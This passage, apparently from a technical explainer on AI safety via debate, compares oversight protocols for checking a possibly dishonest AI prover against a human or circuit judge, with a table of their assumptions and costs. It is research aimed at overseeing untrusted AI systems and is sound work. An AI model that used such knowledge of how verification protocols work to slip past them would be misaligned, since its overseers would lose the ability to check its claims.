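The debaters are not efficient in general. The theorem gives them unlimited computation, and counting primes in a debate remains as hard as before. The added step takes only as much work as running the judge's circuit, so the heavy computation comes from the original debate. If a circuit of manageable size solves the problem directly, the debaters can skip that debate. Alice then writes down the value of every gate in this circuit, Bob checks the values, and both stay efficient, much as in doubly-efficient debate.

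Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that the human effort needed for oversight grows only with log n is too optimistic if people make the judgements. Software can follow Bob's address, but a person who has to decide whether a study is flawed must read its summary, which was 8,000 bits long in the earlier example. The debaters also can't write out a person's judgement as a circuit of gates. The paper leaves open what happens with human judgements and with judges whose workings the debaters can't see.

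### Which assumption replaces which

The table compares each protocol with doubly-efficient debate for a consistent judge. That protocol needs a capable opponent who plays honestly, O(T log T) time for each debater, and at most one human judgement. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors, except in the numbers of samples.

| Protocol | No longer needs | Needs instead | Honest computation | Questions to the human or other oracle |
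| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prover with hashing | An honest opponent | A robust program and a secure hash function | Polynomial in the program's size | 2/ε |
| One prover without hashing | An honest opponent | A robust program and more computation by the verifier | Polynomial in the program's size | d/ε |
| One prover with a low-degree oracle | An honest opponent | An oracle that is a polynomial, and cryptography | Polynomial in the program's size | 1, but not to a person |
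| Rewinding | An honest opponent | A robust program and control over all the prover's memory | Linear in the program's size | 1.8/ε |
| Signed answers | An honest opponent | A trusted signer and cryptography | Polynomial in the program's size | Every question the program asks |
| Debate with few bits read | A program short enough to run in full | Debaters with unlimited computation and a judge whose circuit they know | Often exponential | Human judgements not covered; about log n bits read |

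Rewinding is the most attractive replacement for a second debater when the conclusion rests on pooled evidence and the developer controls the prover's machine. When one bad passage can invalidate the whole result, a second debater still saves far more human work. All the efficient protocols in the table require the prover to run the whole program, so they don't cover arguments too long to write out, which prover–estimator debate was designed to handle.
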